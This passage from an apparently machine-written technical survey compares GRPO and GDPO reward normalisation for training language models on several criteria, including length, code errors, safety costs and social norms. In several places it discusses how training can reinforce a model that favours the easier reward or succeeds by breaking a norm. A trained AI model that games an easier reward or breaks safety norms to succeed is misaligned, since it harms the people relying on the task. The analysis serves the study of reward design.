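The second experiment trained models on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem. Each attempt earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for using at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME competition problems, followed by the share of answers over the token limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% too long | 23.1%, 10.8% too long | 29.4%, 6.5% too long |
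| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% too long | 50.2%, 2.1% too long | 53.1%, 0.2% too long |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% too long | 54.6%, 2.5% too long | 56.9%, 0.1% too long |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both criteria, but all the trained models were less accurate than before training. They had learned to write much shorter answers, which somewhat reduced their accuracy on the hardest problems. On four easier sets of problems, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO on all four with the smallest model, but results for the other two models were mixed.

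The third experiment trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write programs. The model earned points for the share of tests its program passed and for a short answer that passed every test. In some runs it also earned a point for code that ran without errors. The figures are averages across four benchmarks.

| Rewards | Method | Tests passed | Too long | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and length | GRPO | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
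| Tests and length | GDPO | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| Tests, length and errors | GRPO | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Tests, length and errors | GDPO | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With three rewards, the model trained with GDPO passed about as many tests as the one trained with GRPO but broke the other two criteria less often. Adding the third reward reduced the share of tests that the GDPO model passed from 63.4 to 62.0 percent, so normalising each reward separately does not remove the competition between criteria.

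### Paying the easier reward only on success

With both methods in the mathematics experiment, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned almost the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. Keeping an answer short is much easier than solving the problem, so the model learned it first.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a model may concentrate on the easier reward even when the designer gives that reward a lower weight. They tried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for the length reward with DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight of correctness at 1. Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit.

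They had more success with a conditional reward, which pays the point for length only if the answer is also correct:

| Length reward for | Method | AIME accuracy | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Short and correct answers only | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Short and correct answers only | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the conditional reward, GDPO exceeded the original model's 55.4 percent accuracy on AIME-24 and still kept most answers short. Changing the weight also had a more predictable effect. The exact accuracy gain is uncertain because AIME-24 has only 30 problems, although the researchers sampled 16 answers to each.

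A conditional reward also solves the problem of groups in which every attempt fails, because no attempt earns the bonus and all the advantages are zero. But the second criterion has no effect on failed attempts, so a rude failure gets the same reward as a polite one. The same happens in the text worlds when the task reward is multiplied by the norm score.

When only successful attempts can earn the politeness reward, the model learns least about politeness if success is rare. Suppose a model solves 1 percent of its attempts and makes a group of 16 attempts at each problem. About 15 percent of groups contain a success, but only 1.1 percent contain two or more. If the designer adds the two rewards before normalizing them, a single success gets an advantage of 3.75 whether it is polite or not. Politeness can then affect training only in groups with two or more successes that differ in politeness.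 With GDPO and equal weights, a single polite success gets 7.5 before the third step and a rude one gets 3.75, so politeness can also affect training in groups with only one success. If the model never succeeds, neither method teaches it to be polite.

A designer could instead introduce the second criterion later. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) combines GDPO with a weight that gradually increases the influence of an additional reward during training. If the second criterion is a norm, this has the same drawback as gradually introducing a penalty, because the model may first learn to succeed by breaking the norm.

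### Support and objections

Separate normalisation predates GDPO. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that GRPO could improve one objective at the expense of the others, and proposed adjusting each reward for its variance. It reported better results than GRPO on machine translation and instruction following, among other tasks. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) proposed the same normalisation for models that distinguish similar objects in images, such as pet breeds. It too observed that the format reward can reach its maximum early.

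*Two is better than one* (2026) directly compares normalising two rewards separately with adding them before normalisation, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One reward was for agreement between answers and correct format, and the other was for the model's confidence. With separate normalisation, accuracy stayed near its peak, which was 73.0 percent on a set of simple word problems. When the rewards were added first, accuracy peaked early and then declined. Ye and colleagues also report better image captions with GDPO than with GRPO.

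*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) argues that separate normalisation is not always better. It proves that adding the rewards before normalising preserves the relative weights the designer gave them, whereas normalising each reward first changes those weights according to how much each reward varies within the group. Adding first is therefore the right choice if the designer means that one success is worth ten polite answers, while separate normalisation is more suitable if both criteria should have a similar influence on learning.

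*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports less favourable results in its training logs. None of the four versions of GDPO beat a simpler method that gave additional rewards only for correct answers. The paper attributes several of these failures to a weakened correctness signal, which is consistent with the problem of a polite failure getting as much credit as a success. But one version was unstable and another ran out of memory, so these runs are not a reliable test of the idea.

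*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness of GDPO. Once a model has almost mastered a criterion, the remaining differences in that reward may be mostly noise, but normalising each reward separately enlarges them to the same scale as the other rewards. The paper's method, stage-aware weighting, weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across the batch divided by the mean.

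Suppose 95 percent of attempts have the right format and 10 percent solve the task. The coefficients are then 0.23 for format and 3 for the task. With GDPO, the weights add up to the number of rewards, which is two here, so format gets 0.14 and the task gets 1.86. The weights change as the model improves, and calculating them added less than 3 percent to training time.

He and colleagues repeated the experiment with tool calls and tested the models on a newer version of the benchmark:

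| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.55% | 36.27% |
| GRPO with stage-aware weights | 33.53% | 36.35% |
| GDPO | 33.82% | 35.58% |
| GDPO with stage-aware weights | 34.02% | 36.62% |

GDPO did worse than GRPO with the larger model, contrary to Liu and colleagues' result. Most of the differences are below one point, and averaging four evaluations of each model does not measure how much results would vary between training runs. On a summarisation task, stage-aware weights raised GDPO's score from 18.80 to 19.07 out of 20.

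The model also learned the two criteria in a different order than in the mathematics experiment. Correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, before the model had learned the format. A designer therefore cannot assume that the task is always harder to learn than the second criterion.

Stage-aware weighting does not help if every attempt in the batch fails. The task reward then does not vary, so the second criterion gets all the weight. The method could also be risky for a safety norm. If a model breaks the norm in 1 percent of attempts and solves the task in half of them, a reward for compliance gets only 9 percent of the total weight, even though a designer may care most about these rare violations. Recording each violation as a positive cost instead would give the norm 91 percent for the same behaviour. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measure changes when a constant is added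 to a reward.

### Safety and social norms

The arithmetic for a group in which every attempt failed also applies to safety scores, because group normalisation treats them like any other number. Experiments support keeping safety separate from the task reward, but this evidence is less direct because they compare training as a whole and do not isolate such groups.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses a 10-by-10 grid where an agent earns a reward only at its goal. A fifth of the squares contain lava, and the agent incurs a cost for stepping on one or letting its battery run low. The algorithm adjusts the weight of each cost to keep violations within 1 percent. If it adds the rewards and costs before normalising, changing one weight also alters the influence of the others. Normalising them separately led to more stable learning.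 The paper reports that the method also satisfied its constraints better in a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, without reducing performance.

If no attempt in a group reaches the goal and only the lava cost differs, the weight on that cost cancels out when the algorithm adds the terms before normalising, so changing the weight has no effect on that group. Normalising the terms separately restores the effect, but the safest attempt still gets the highest advantage. In this grid, an agent can stay where it is and recharge, so the safest attempt may be one that never moves. This follows from the rules of the grid, and Girgis and colleagues do not report it as a result.

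*SafeDojo* (2026) applies a similar method to a robot model, because training with a fixed penalty may still favour unsafe attempts that earn a high task reward.

The closest example of training a language model on a social norm is a simulated caregiver for people with dementia. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to talk to a simulated patient. They rewarded it for completing the care task, for respectful conduct, for the patient's final state, and for reducing distress and resistance during the conversation. A separate judge checked for safety violations, such as giving permission for something unsafe.

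Normalising each criterion separately would not be enough here to stop training from reinforcing unsafe behaviour. Suppose only one of four attempts is unsafe, and only that attempt meets three other criteria. With equal weights, it gets 1.5 for each of those criteria and −1.5 for safety, so its total advantage is 3 and training would make it more likely.

Song and colleagues therefore use a veto, which replaces the whole advantage of an unsafe attempt with a fixed negative number, −λ, and leaves the advantages of safe attempts unchanged. The veto still penalises unsafe attempts when the task reward is zero for every attempt, or when all the attempts are unsafe and a normalised safety score would be zero for each.

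Song and colleagues state that an unsafe attempt always has a lower advantage than a safe one, but this is guaranteed only if λ is greater than 5. Their method ranks the attempts on five measures, each from −1 to 1, so a safe but otherwise poor attempt can have an advantage as low as −5. They report better results than competing methods, but their method also changes the other rewards, so the improvement does not measure the effect of the veto alone.

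Another option is to replace group normalisation with a critic, as PPO does. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used PPO to train language models to pursue a goal in conversation without damaging the relationship with the other person. A language model scored every turn on six criteria, with more weight on the relationship early in the conversation and on the goal in the middle.

When the other speaker was Qwen2.5-7B, all four trained models improved on both measures. For example, LLaMA3.1-8B's goal achievement rate rose from 44.3 to 50.2 percent, and its relationship score rose from 21.7 to 31.2. Good relationships can help a speaker get agreement, so the second criterion may have helped the models achieve their goals. A norm that requires the model to give up its goal would be a harder test.
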